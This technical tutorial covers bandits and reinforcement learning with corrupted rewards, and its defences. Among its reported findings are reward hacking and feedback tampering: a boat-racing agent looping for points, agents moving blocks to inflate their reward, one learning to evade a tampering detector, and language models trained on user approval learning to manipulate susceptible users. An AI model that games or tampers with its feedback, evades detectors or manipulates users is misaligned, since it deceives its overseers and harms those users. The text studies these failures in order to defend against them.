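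Writing S for Σ log T/Δ, the regret bound for Tsallis-INF is of order

S + √(S × C).

With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, S is about 138. If the corruption budget C is 10,000, the regret bound is about 1,300, ignoring constants, which is well below C.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound of order C, because the √C bound applies to regret calculated from the corrupted rewards. Using those rewards is right if the corruption changes what the controller earns, as in Lykouris and colleagues' example of a restaurant that gets lower ratings because construction next door makes it less pleasant for a while. It is wrong for false clicks, which earn nothing. Wang, Zuo and colleagues note that regret on the true rewards can differ from regret on the corrupted ones by up to 2C, which is 20,000 when C is 10,000.

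Bounds of this type also exist for linear bandits, in which d features describe each action and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, so trying one action gives information about others. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, Zhao and Tan (2026) show that actions that make learning easy on clean data don't always make corruption easy to tolerate. In one family of problems, the difficulty on clean data stays constant as the smallest gap Δ shrinks, but for large enough C and T every algorithm has regret of at least order √(C/Δ) in some case, up to a limit of √T. Their algorithm nearly matches this bound, with Δ raised to the power −129/256 instead of −1/2.

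### When the adversary sees the action

A strong adversary can exploit inverse-probability weighting. If the learner chooses an action with probability 0.01, changing its reward by 1 shifts the estimated total by 100. A weak adversary gains nothing from this on average, because he has to commit to the change in every round and the learner draws the action in only one round out of 100. A strong adversary sees the draw, so he can change the reward only in that round. The parallel copies and BARBAR also rely on the adversary not knowing the draw, so Wang, Zuo and colleagues conclude that these defences don't work against a strong adversary.

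When the corruption budget C is unknown, one option is an elimination algorithm that works in phases, each twice as long as the last. The budget it assumes starts at a cap and later halves with each phase. If the assumed budget becomes too small, the algorithm may drop the best action, but the actions it keeps are still nearly as good. Its regret over T rounds with K actions is of order √(KT) + KC², so the bound no longer guarantees sublinear regret once C reaches about √T. Any algorithm with a regret bound of the form T^α + C^β, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1, must have β ≥ 1/α. Accepting regret of order T^(3/4) without corruption could therefore reduce the corruption term to C^(4/3) at best.

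He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, defend linear bandits by giving less weight to observations from unfamiliar actions. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, repeats these steps:

1. It fits the feature weights to past rewards by weighted regression.
2. For each available action, it adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward, then chooses the action with the highest total.
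3. It gives the new observation a weight of min(1, α/u), where u is the uncertainty about the chosen action and α is a constant set by the designer.

If α is 0.1, an observation with uncertainty 0.2 gets half weight, and one with uncertainty 0.1 or less gets full weight. A single altered reward can shift an uncertain estimate a long way, and the weight reduces that shift. The total effect of the corruption, measured against the learner's own uncertainty, is at most αC. Setting α to about √d/C keeps this effect no larger than that of ordinary noise.

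Unlike an outlier filter, this weight doesn't depend on the new reward, so an unusually high or low value counts as much as an average one from the same action.

When C is known, CW-OFUL has regret of order d√T + dC, which matches the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. If C is unknown, the designer can assume a limit of √T. The regret is then of order d√T as long as C is below √T, but there is no useful guarantee above that limit. He et al. prove that any algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data fails at about the same level of corruption.

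These linear results assume that the true relation between features and reward stays fixed. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) allows that relation to change in every round, while a strong adversary also alters the recorded rewards. Its algorithm limits how far a single reward can shift an estimate, and each action's limit doesn't depend on the inverse of that action's probability. For K actions, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC. The best earlier bound was √(d³T) + dC, whose first term is at least √d times larger than necessary. The algorithm needs to know C. To apply it to a continuous range of actions, one must divide the range into a number of actions that grows exponentially with d, which is impractical when there are many features.

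The next table compares the bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Adversary | Must know C? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with a wider margin | Strong | Yes | Σ 1/Δ + KC |
| Parallel copies | Weak | No | KC × Σ 1/Δ |
| BARBAR | Weak | No | Σ 1/Δ + KC |
| Tsallis-INF | Weak | No | Σ 1/Δ + √(C × Σ 1/Δ), counting corrupted rewards as real |
| Phased elimination | Strong | No | √(KT) + KC² |
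| CW-OFUL | Strong | Yes | d√T + dC |
| CW-OFUL, assuming C is at most √T | Strong | No | d√T if C is below √T |
| Di and Gu's algorithm | Strong, with changing rewards | Yes | √(dT log K) + dC |

When there are few actions and a believable limit on C, elimination with a wider margin is the natural first choice. It is simple, it works against a strong adversary, and the designer can calculate beforehand how much reward it may lose. But it assumes that each action's average reward stays fixed. If the workload changes and a different action becomes best, the algorithm may already have eliminated that action, and the proof applies only if the change is counted as corruption.

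The limit also has to suit the length of the run. A limit of √T false clicks in T rounds allows one in 1,000 over a million rounds, but only one in 10,000 over 100 million. A controller that acts once a second completes a million rounds in less than 12 days, and faults that occur at a constant rate will eventually exceed any limit that grows more slowly than T.

### What happens under a steady skew

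A skew of 0.01 in each of 1,000,000 rounds makes C = 10,000. With two actions, BARBAR's corruption term is 20,000 before constants. The KC² term for phased elimination is 200 million, far more than the learner could lose. CW-OFUL with an assumed limit of √T = 1,000 has no guarantee, because C is ten times that limit.

But the same skew may do no harm if it preserves the order of the actions' average rewards. The learner still finds the best action if every reward is 0.01 too high, or if a counter lowers every reward by 3%. Problems can arise if the controller compares the average reward with a fixed threshold, or if some rewards are already at the top of the range and can't rise.

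A skew that differs between actions can change their order. If A is truly better than B by Δ, and the skews are s(A) and s(B), the recorded gap is

Δ − (s(B) − s(A)).

The best action still looks best as long as its true lead over every other action is larger than the most the skew can shrink that lead. If the skew can raise or lower any action's reward by up to 0.01, a lead above 0.02 is enough. If it can only raise rewards, a lead above 0.01 is enough. Jun and colleagues prove a version of this for an attacker who subtracts a constant from the reward of every action except the one he wants chosen. He succeeds only if the constant is larger than the gap between that action and the best one.

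A skew that leaves the better action ahead can still slow learning. If the true gap between two actions' mean rewards is 0.03 and the recorded gap is 0.02, the learner needs about 2.25 times as many trials to tell them apart.

When the difference in skew exceeds the gap, the rewards alone can't identify the best action. Suppose the learner records clicks on 50% of A's displays and 50.5% of B's. If both figures are accurate, B is better by 0.005. If a fault adds one percentage point to B's rate, B's true rate is 49.5% and A is better by 0.005. The recorded clicks have the same distribution in both cases, so any algorithm chooses B in the same expected share p of rounds. It loses an average of 0.005 × (1 − p) clicks per round in the first case and 0.005 × p in the second. These losses add up to 0.005, so at least one of them is 0.0025 or more, which is at least 2,500 clicks over a million rounds.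 Collecting more data doesn't lower this minimum loss per round.

Even an ordinary algorithm, however, has a limited loss per round. The action with the highest recorded average is worse than the best action by at most the difference between their skews, which is no more than 0.02 if each action's skew is at most 0.01 in either direction. Gupta and colleagues use similar reasoning for corruption at a fixed random rate η. The corruption shifts each action's mean by up to η, and standard elimination has regret of order ηT plus its usual regret on clean data. A robust algorithm is therefore most useful against bursts of corruption and has little advantage against a steady skew.

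To correct a skew, the controller needs information from outside the reward stream. An engineer could randomly select 1,000 of B's records and check each click against a trusted source. If 1% of the records are false, the estimated skew will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. The engineer could instead compare the click rate in B's ordinary records with the rate in a separate trusted sample, but would need about 50,000 records in each for the same precision, because natural variation in clicks would no longer cancel out. The engineer should also check A's records, since the choice between the two actions depends on the difference in their skews.

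## Protecting reinforcement learning when actions can alter the feedback

In a bandit problem, a false reward distorts the estimated value of one action. In reinforcement learning, actions also move the system from one state to another, and the learner values each state by the rewards that may follow it. A false reward in one state therefore distorts the estimated value of every state that can lead to it.

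Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate towards

r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, b) over the actions b available in s′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a broken sensor always reads 1 in a state whose true reward is 0. If the controller can stay there, the state appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A state one step away with no reward of its own appears to be worth 9, and one ten steps away 3.5. The sensor works properly in those other states, so a filter that checks their rewards finds nothing wrong.

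A sensor that fails in one state out of 1,000 affects about 0.1% of the data if the controller visits all states equally often. But once the controller has learned the values above, it goes to the faulty state and stays there, so nearly all its new data is false.

### A model of corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds corruption to the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Each state s has a true reward r and a corruption function C_s, and the learner observes C_s(r). Regret counts only true rewards. A corrupt state gives the same false reading on every visit, so the total corruption has no limit, whereas the bandit proofs assume a limited corruption budget.

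One example is a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again. It scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would have but lost every race. In the model, the states on that loop have a high observed reward and a true reward of 0.

Everitt and colleagues first prove that no learner can cope with arbitrary corruption. Any environment with rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption hides the change. The learner observes the same rewards in both, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 per step. For example, if the observed rewards in two states are always 1 and 0, the true rewards may match them or be reversed. A policy that spends a share x of its time in the first state earns x per step in one case and 1 − x in the other, so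 in one of them it loses at least half a point per step. In general, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The designer can avoid this result only by assuming something about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states are safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They considered assuming that every observed reward is close to the true reward, but this fails in their own examples, such as the boat's loop, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero.

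Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't help an ordinary learner much. Even in an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state and stay there and most states give high reward, average regret can come close to the maximum, reaching as much as 0.96 per step with 25 risky states. The same holds for a Bayesian agent that treats readings only as evidence about the true reward. Its prior may imply that some high readings are false, but it can't identify which ones because all its evidence about a state comes from readings taken in that state.

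### Feedback about a state from somewhere else

The solution is to let the learner observe a state's reward from other states. Suppose a server's monitoring program drops slow requests from its records when the server is overloaded, so it reports the best response times when the server is slowest. Timed test requests from another machine, the outside reference suggested for outlier filters, would still show the delays.

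Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can find every true reward if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- a safe state reveals its reward;
- more than 2q states reveal its reward.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most two states are corrupt, at least three of any five observers are correct, and those three agree. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's only observer is itself, so the conditions hold only if every state is safe or none is corrupt.

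Some sources of feedback meet the conditions more easily than others. A person who evaluates recorded situations in a laboratory can judge any state from a safe one. Watching an expert act is less reliable for two reasons. The expert's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states, and the learner may misread all of those choices for the same reason.

The proof assumes that an error depends on where the observer is. This assumption fits a broken sensor but not a bias that all the observers share. If every reviewer prefers long answers, a majority vote among them will also favor long answers. The proof's bound on learning time is also far too loose for planning, because it relies on the agent moving at random. For a 5-by-5 grid with five actions, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps.

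### Choosing at random among good-looking states

Without a second source of feedback, the controller can avoid seeking the state with the highest observed reward. A quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. This works if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In the easy environments described above, with 0.1% of states corrupt, the best threshold keeps average regret to about 0.06 per step.

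Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and the rest had a reward of 0.1. The next table gives the average reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning: observed | Q-learning: true | Quantilising: true (threshold 0.2) | Quantilising: true (threshold 0.5) | Quantilising: true (threshold 0.8) |
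|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better on average, but its result in each run depended on which tile it happened to pick, so some runs earned close to 0.9 and others almost nothing.

The scores with one goal tile are lower than the stated rule predicts. Only the goal and the corrupt tile exceed any of the three thresholds, so an even choice between them should earn 0.45 at each threshold. The same reasoning predicts 0.6 for two goals and 0.72 for four, which roughly match the results. Something else must have lowered the one-goal scores, and the published account doesn't explain what. The experiments also didn't test feedback from other states, so only the proof supports it.

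### Correcting rewards with known error rates

If errors in the reward occur at random and the designer knows how often, the learner can correct for them. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward.

Suppose true rewards are 1 or 0, the instrument reads 20% of the ones as zeros, and it reads 10% of the zeros as ones. Call these error rates e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1. The surrogates are

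- for a reading of 1: (1 − e₀)/(1 − e₁ − e₀) = 0.9/0.7 = 1.286;
- for a reading of 0: −e₀/(1 − e₁ − e₀) = −0.1/0.7 = −0.143.

When the true reward is 1, the average surrogate is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. When the true reward is 0, the average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

A bandit learner could find the best action without this correction, because an action with success rate p produces a reading of 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.7p, which preserves the order of the actions. In reinforcement learning, the extra 0.1 accumulates over the steps. Suppose a controller can finish a job at once for a reward of 1, or wander for 20 steps and earn nothing. Finishing gives an average reading of 0.8, but wandering gives an average total of 20 × 0.1 = 2. The surrogate rewards restore the true averages of 1 and 0.

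For more than two reward levels, the method puts the error rates in a matrix whose rows each give the probabilities of the possible readings for one true reward. Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by the list of true reward levels gives the surrogates. The method first sorts continuous rewards into intervals. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework*, from a later paper on perturbed rewards (2024), extends the matrix model to continuous readings and to errors that change which policy looks best.

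The correction makes each reward noisier. For an action that succeeds half the time, the variance rises from 0.25 to about 0.51, so the learner needs about twice as many observations. As e₁ + e₀ approaches 1, the readings stop carrying information and the variance grows without limit.

Wang, Liu and Li tested the method on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200. They changed some of the readings to −1. At a noise level of 0.7, Q-learning averaged 57 with the raw readings, 178 with readings corrected using known error rates, and 172 with readings corrected using estimated rates. If 70% of the readings are −1, the average reading is −0.4, so an agent learning from raw readings loses less by dropping the pole early. The correction also improved results on Atari video games on average, but not for every game. At the lowest noise level,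 correcting with known rates lowered the score on Alien from 1,835 to 1,737.

The method for estimating the error rates works only when a given action in a given state always earns the same true reward. It treats the most common reading as the truth and counts the others as errors. An action that truly succeeds half the time would produce a reading of 1 in 45% of trials here, so the method would treat its true reward as always 0.

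Language-model training often uses an automatic verifier to mark answers right or wrong, but verifiers can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested two corrections. The first is a surrogate reward of this kind. The second reweights the policy updates and needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers, which an appeals procedure estimated during training. Both improved training, and the second was more stable under heavy noise.

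### Error rates that depend on the action

The correction fails if the designer applies the same error rates to actions whose error rates differ. For example, suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time, with the error rates above. Action B succeeds 50% of the time, but its instrument reads 5% of ones as zeros and 30% of zeros as ones. The instrument then reads 1 in 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 62.5% of B's trials.

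| Action | True mean | Average reading | Corrected with A's rates | Corrected with its own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With A's rates for both, the learner chooses B and loses 0.1 per round, however much data it collects.

An audit against a trusted source, like the one for false clicks, can estimate each action's error rates. In 400 randomly chosen records of B, about 200 have a true reward of 0, and about 60 of those read 1, which gives the 30% rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Of the 200 or so with a true reward of 1, about 10 read 0. With these rates, the corrected mean for B is typically off by about 0.03.

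The audited outcomes alone would give B's mean about as precisely. The error rates are more useful because they also apply in situations where B succeeds more or less often, provided the instrument makes errors at the same rates there. The engineer has to repeat the audit as the policy moves into new states and include records that read 0 as well as those that read 1. Checking only the records that read 1 would show that 24% of them are false, but that percentage changes with B's success rate even if the instrument's error rates stay the same.

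### Asking about an action the controller didn't take

Error-rate correction assumes the controller can't influence the instrument. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues studied agents that can alter their own feedback. For instance, a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction might learn to make the user easier to satisfy.

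Their method uses approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The learner can therefore maximise the immediate rating and ignore later ones, which removes any reason to set up future chances to tamper. Each step of the policy-gradient version works as follows:

1. The program observes the state s and draws two actions independently from the current policy, a to carry out and k to ask about.
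2. It carries out a.
3. The supervisor rates k in state s.
4. The program receives the rating plus any corruption c that a has caused.
5. It uses the result to change the probability of k.

If d is the true rating, the average update is

E[(d + c) × ∇ log π(k)] = E[d × ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)].

The corruption separates into its own term because a and k are independent. That term is zero because ∇ log π averages to zero over all possible actions, as it did for the fixed baseline in policy-gradient training. The corruption therefore adds noise but doesn't push the policy in any direction.

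Suppose an agent can "work", which has a true rating of 1, or "tamper", which has a true rating of 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, tampering is rated 10 and working is rated 1. If it instead chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, and it tampers half the time, the ratings average 1 + 5 = 6 for working and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering. Working stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers.

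The same idea needs a correction in Q-learning. When the policy favours tampering, the program both tampers more often and asks about tampering more often, so over the whole run those questions coincide with inflated ratings. Dividing each update by the probability of asking that question removes this correlation. Uesato and colleagues ran a version of the two-action example 100 times for each method. The learner preferred the right action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction, in 15% without it, and in none when it asked about the action it took.

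### The apple-gathering experiment

The main experiment used a simulated room where an agent collected apples. The program stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks in the same room, and the agent could push them. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10. The return in the next table is the true reward.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
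|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary learning came with approval, before any decoupling. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more. In the last row, an agent with nothing to gain still knocked the blocks about in 6% of episodes. The results average only two training runs, and the supervisor was a network already trained on the true rewards, so the approval agents started with much better guidance than a person would usually give.

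The detector caught all the tampering by a separate agent that had been trained without it. But when an agent trained against the detector, it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A filter's accuracy on old data therefore doesn't show how well it will perform once the policy can benefit from its mistakes.

### Where decoupled approval can fail

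The method requires the supervisor to judge actions that never happened. A person can often do this for a proposed edit to a document, but a core counter can't measure how many cores the customer would have used if the controller had left 8 instead of 5. The method therefore doesn't suit the core-lending controller unless someone can simulate the missing outcome.

The proof also assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own rating. In the two-action example, suppose tampering adds 10 only to the ratings of questions about tampering, and let p be the probability that the agent tampers. Questions about tampering then have an average rating of 10p, while questions about working have an average rating of 1. The policy moves away from tampering if p starts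 below 0.1 and towards it if p starts above 0.1. Starting with a safe policy therefore still helps, but the proof's guarantee no longer holds.

*MONA* (2025) develops the approach. It adds the immediate reward to an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, and optimises only the current step. This reduces the incentive for schemes that need many steps to succeed. The agent can still exploit errors within a single step, which *MONA* treats as the easier problem.

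### Learning when the transitions are corrupt too

Corruption-robust reinforcement learning extends the corruption budgets of the bandit literature to problems with many states. In *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the main new difficulty is that an adversary can corrupt the transitions as well as the rewards. On a server, another program might seize the processor during some episodes, so that a normally safe action leads to an overload. The learner then learns the wrong outcomes for its actions, even if every reward is accurate. The paper's exploration routine is too slow to run in practice.

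When nobody knows the amount of corruption, *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) runs learners that assume different amounts and compares their rewards. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) summarises the best general result as regret of order

√K + C_L + C_P,

where K is the number of episodes, C_L is the total corruption of the losses (or rewards) and C_P is that of the transitions. The formula leaves out factors that don't depend on K, and a matching lower bound exists. Over a million episodes, √K is 1,000. A fault that adds one unit of corruption in 1% of episodes contributes 10,000, so it dominates the bound.

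The bound does not depend on the reward corruption if regret is measured against the best policy for the corrupted environment. As with Tsallis-INF, this measure is right only if the altered rewards are the controller's actual rewards.

Some recent bounds improve with a larger gap between good and bad actions. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves regret of order U + √(UC), plus smaller terms, where

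U = H²S⁴A × log²(T)/Δ

for H steps per episode, S states, A actions, T episodes and a smallest gap of Δ. With 5 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a gap of 0.1, U exceeds the most the learner could possibly lose until about a billion episodes, ignoring constants. An engineer can use such a result to choose between designs, but not to predict a real controller's losses.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) presents a more practical algorithm. It stores past rewards for each state-action pair and gives Q-learning their trimmed mean instead of the latest reward. This stops a few extreme rewards from distorting the value estimates of other states, even if the false rewards have no upper limit. It can't help in a state where every reading is false. Trimming is also still biased against rare but genuine rewards, and this bias spreads through the value estimates.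 For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and every reward estimate is 0.1 too low, every value estimate is 1 too low.

### Corrupted human feedback for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method fits a reward model to the choices and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the choices without a separate reward model.

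If people pick the wrong answer at random with probability e, a true preference of p appears as

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p).

If e, the rate at which labels are randomly flipped, is 10%, a 90% preference appears as 82%. The better answer is still preferred most of the time, so random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that depend on the answers are more harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists people's preference for fluent but wrong answers as a common example, and suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies.

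Suppose careful experts would prefer a correct answer to a fluent wrong one 70% of the time, but ordinary reviewers reverse that judgment in 60% of cases. The correct answer then wins only 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46% of comparisons. Correcting for a uniform error rate of 10% gives 45%, which still favors the wrong answer, while correcting for the true rate of 60% recovers the 70%.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) builds this kind of correction into DPO. A classifier uses features of the answers to estimate the chance that each label is reversed, and the training loss takes that chance into account. The method's success depends on how accurate those estimates are. A low win rate for the correct answer could mean that reviewers made mistakes or that they preferred the other answer, and trusted labels are the safest way to tell which.

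Deliberate manipulation has received less attention when the preference data is fixed in advance. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) finds that most robust methods for such data address random noise, and proposes versions of DPO to defend against an attacker who can reverse a limited number of labels. It also cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false comparisons may need many of them. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies problems with several interacting agents, where an attacker can alter a fixed share of the data arbitrarily. Its first algorithm requires the data to cover all the relevant behaviour, since robust estimation cannot supply missing comparisons.

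Unlike a fixed dataset, live users can react to the model. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. The policy had found the states where feedback was wrong, much as Q-learning found the corrupt tile. A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including no manipulable users.

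### What each defence has to assume

| Defence | What has to be true | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from other states | Each state has a safe observer or more than 2q observers | An error that all observers share |
| Quantilising | Good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones | A single good state among several corrupt ones |
| Error-rate correction | The designer knows the error rates wherever they differ | Rates that change with the action or the policy |
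| Decoupled approval | The supervisor can judge untried actions, and tampering affects all ratings equally | An action that raises only its own rating |
| Corruption-budget methods | Total corruption grows more slowly than the number of episodes | A steady fault |
| Trimmed mean for each state and action | Few bad readings in each group | A state that always reads wrong |
| Preference correction | The model of reviewers' errors is right | A bias that the model leaves out |

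For a controller with physical sensors, the best place to start is usually an independent measurement that the controller's actions can't affect, because it can reveal a steady fault and supply the error rates for a correction. If people provide the feedback and can judge a proposed action in advance, decoupled approval removes much of the incentive to tamper, and it can run alongside a detector. Corruption-budget methods are better suited to short bursts of bad data, as with bandits.

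## Testing the filter and watching it in operation

Each defence described so far depends on an assumption about the faults, such as how often they occur or whether the controller's actions affect them. Before deployment, an engineer can test a filter by adding known faults to good data, a method called fault injection. After deployment nobody knows which records are wrong, so the engineer has to look for signs of trouble in what the filter rejects.

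### Injecting faults

Testing should start with random faults because they are the simplest. The engineer corrupts a fixed share of records, chosen at random, and repeats the test at several rates, such as 1%, 5% and 20%. SmartOverclock's bad-reading experiment used random faults. This kind of test finds programming errors in the filter and the fault rate at which too few good records remain. It can't reveal a bias that depends on the action, because the faults affect all actions at the same rate.

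The next test uses faults related to the controller's actions. Suppose the core-lending controller leaves the customer 3 or 5 cores with equal probability and learns the average score of each choice. Under the earlier scoring rule, the true averages are 2 and 3 points. The engineer delays one record in eight so that the age check rejects it, though the record is still accurate.

| Records delayed | Share rejected | Average for 3 cores | Average for 5 cores | Learner's choice |
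|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5 cores |
| One in eight, at random | 12.5% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5 cores |
| Half the saturated windows with 3 cores left | 12.5% | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3 cores |

Without the age check, the learner would have used the delayed records and found averages of 2 and 3 in every row. In the last row, the filter therefore makes the controller lose 1 point per window, even though it rejects exactly the records it was built to reject. A test that only counted the faults the filter caught would miss this loss. The engineer has to train one learner with the filter and one without it on the same records, and compare their choices.

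The last test is gradual drift, which the engineer should run in two versions. In one, a server's true response time rises from 100 to 130 milliseconds over an hour. In the other, the true time stays at 100 milliseconds, but the timer's readings drift upwards by the same amount. The learner should follow the rise only when it is real. Both versions produce the same recorded numbers, so a filter that uses only those numbers must fail one of the two tests.

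The outside reference suggested for outlier filters can tell them apart. With its alarm set at 15 ms, the controller detects the faulty timer after about 30 minutes. A timer that drifts by 14 ms and then stops drifting never sets off the alarm, so the test report should also state the largest error that can persist undetected.

### Scoring with randomly chosen actions

Two learners that control separate servers soon take different actions and so receive different data. The engineer can avoid this by training both learners on the same log of randomly chosen actions, corrupted in the same way, and scoring their final policies on a second log without injected faults. The outlier filter under test must not remove anything from the second log, or its bias would affect the score.

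Agarwal and colleagues apply inverse-probability weighting to a log of this kind to score any policy without running it. For N records, the estimated score is

(1/N) × Σ (reward / probability of the logged action),

where the sum includes only the records in which the policy would have chosen the logged action.

Suppose the second log covers 12,000 windows, or five minutes, in which the controller left 3, 5 or 10 cores with probability 1/3 each. About 4,000 windows count towards the policy of always leaving 5 cores, each with a weight of 3. The estimates should be near 3 points for leaving 5 cores and 2 points for leaving 3. The estimated difference is typically off by about 0.12, so five minutes of data is enough to show that the filtered learner in the last row of the table made the worse choice.

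Engineers can use the same log to evaluate many policies. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that the data needed for 21 A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users, could evaluate a billion policies. Comparing many filter settings therefore takes little extra data as well.

Replaying a fixed log can't reveal a feedback loop, because the learner's choices don't affect the data it receives next. In the core-lending example, the engineer can record the customer's needs while leaving the customer all 10 cores, then simulate what the controller would have recorded after any choice. Both learners can then run on the same sequence of needs, each receiving the feedback its own choices produce. If those choices would change later demand, the simulation has to include that effect, or the engineer has to run a small live trial.

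### Comparing rejection rates between actions

Once the controller is running, the engineer can keep repeating the earlier comparison of rejection rates between actions. Suppose the filter rejects 20 of 1,000 observations under action A and 60 of 1,000 under action B. If both actions had the same underlying rate, the best estimate of it would be p = 80/2,000 = 4%. The standard error of the difference would be

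√(0.04 × 0.96 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0088.

The observed difference is 0.04, so z = 0.04/0.0088, or about 4.6. A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 200,000 tests. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that rejections are independent. If faults come in bursts of ten, the data contains two bursts under A and six under B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The engineer should then count bursts instead of records.

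There can be a real difference between actions even if the action doesn't affect the filter. Suppose the filter rejects 1% of records from quiet windows and 9% from busy ones, whatever the action. If the controller takes action A in 875 quiet and 125 busy windows, the filter rejects 8.75 + 11.25 = 20 records on average. If the controller takes action B in 375 quiet and 625 busy windows, the filter rejects 3.75 + 56.25 = 60 on average. Using only randomly chosen actions, as before, rules out this explanation, and so does comparing the actions within each context.

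If the difference remains, its cause is still unknown. Action B may disturb the sensor, or it may produce unusual outcomes that the filter misclassifies as errors. The z-score also doesn't measure the size of any bias in the average reward.

Calculating the range of possible average rewards may show whether the bias from filtering matters. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the filter rejects 2% of the records under A and 6% under B. The kept records average 0.60 under A and 0.65 under B. A's full average would be 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588 if every rejected reward was 0, and 0.608 if every one was 1. B's range is 0.611 to 0.671, which is entirely above A's, so apart from sampling error, B is better whatever the rejected rewards were. If B's kept records averaged 0.62 instead, its range would be 0.583 to 0.643. That overlaps A's range, so the engineer would need to examine the rejected records.

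Even when a filter rejects records at equal rates under two actions, it can bias the results enough to reverse the actions' ranking. Suppose the filter rejects 40 of 1,000 records under each action, but the rejected records are all successes under A and all failures under B. If A succeeds 500 times and B 480 times, the success rate among kept records is 460/960 = 47.9% for A and 480/960 = 50% for B. The learner will prefer B, even though A succeeds more often. Comparing rejection rates would not detect this bias, so monitoring must also include the earlier comparison of kept and rejected outcomes.

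### Checking the rates continuously

An ordinary significance test is valid for a single look at the data. If an engineer runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate ten times, at equal intervals as the data grows, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A monitor that tests after every record will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing is wrong.

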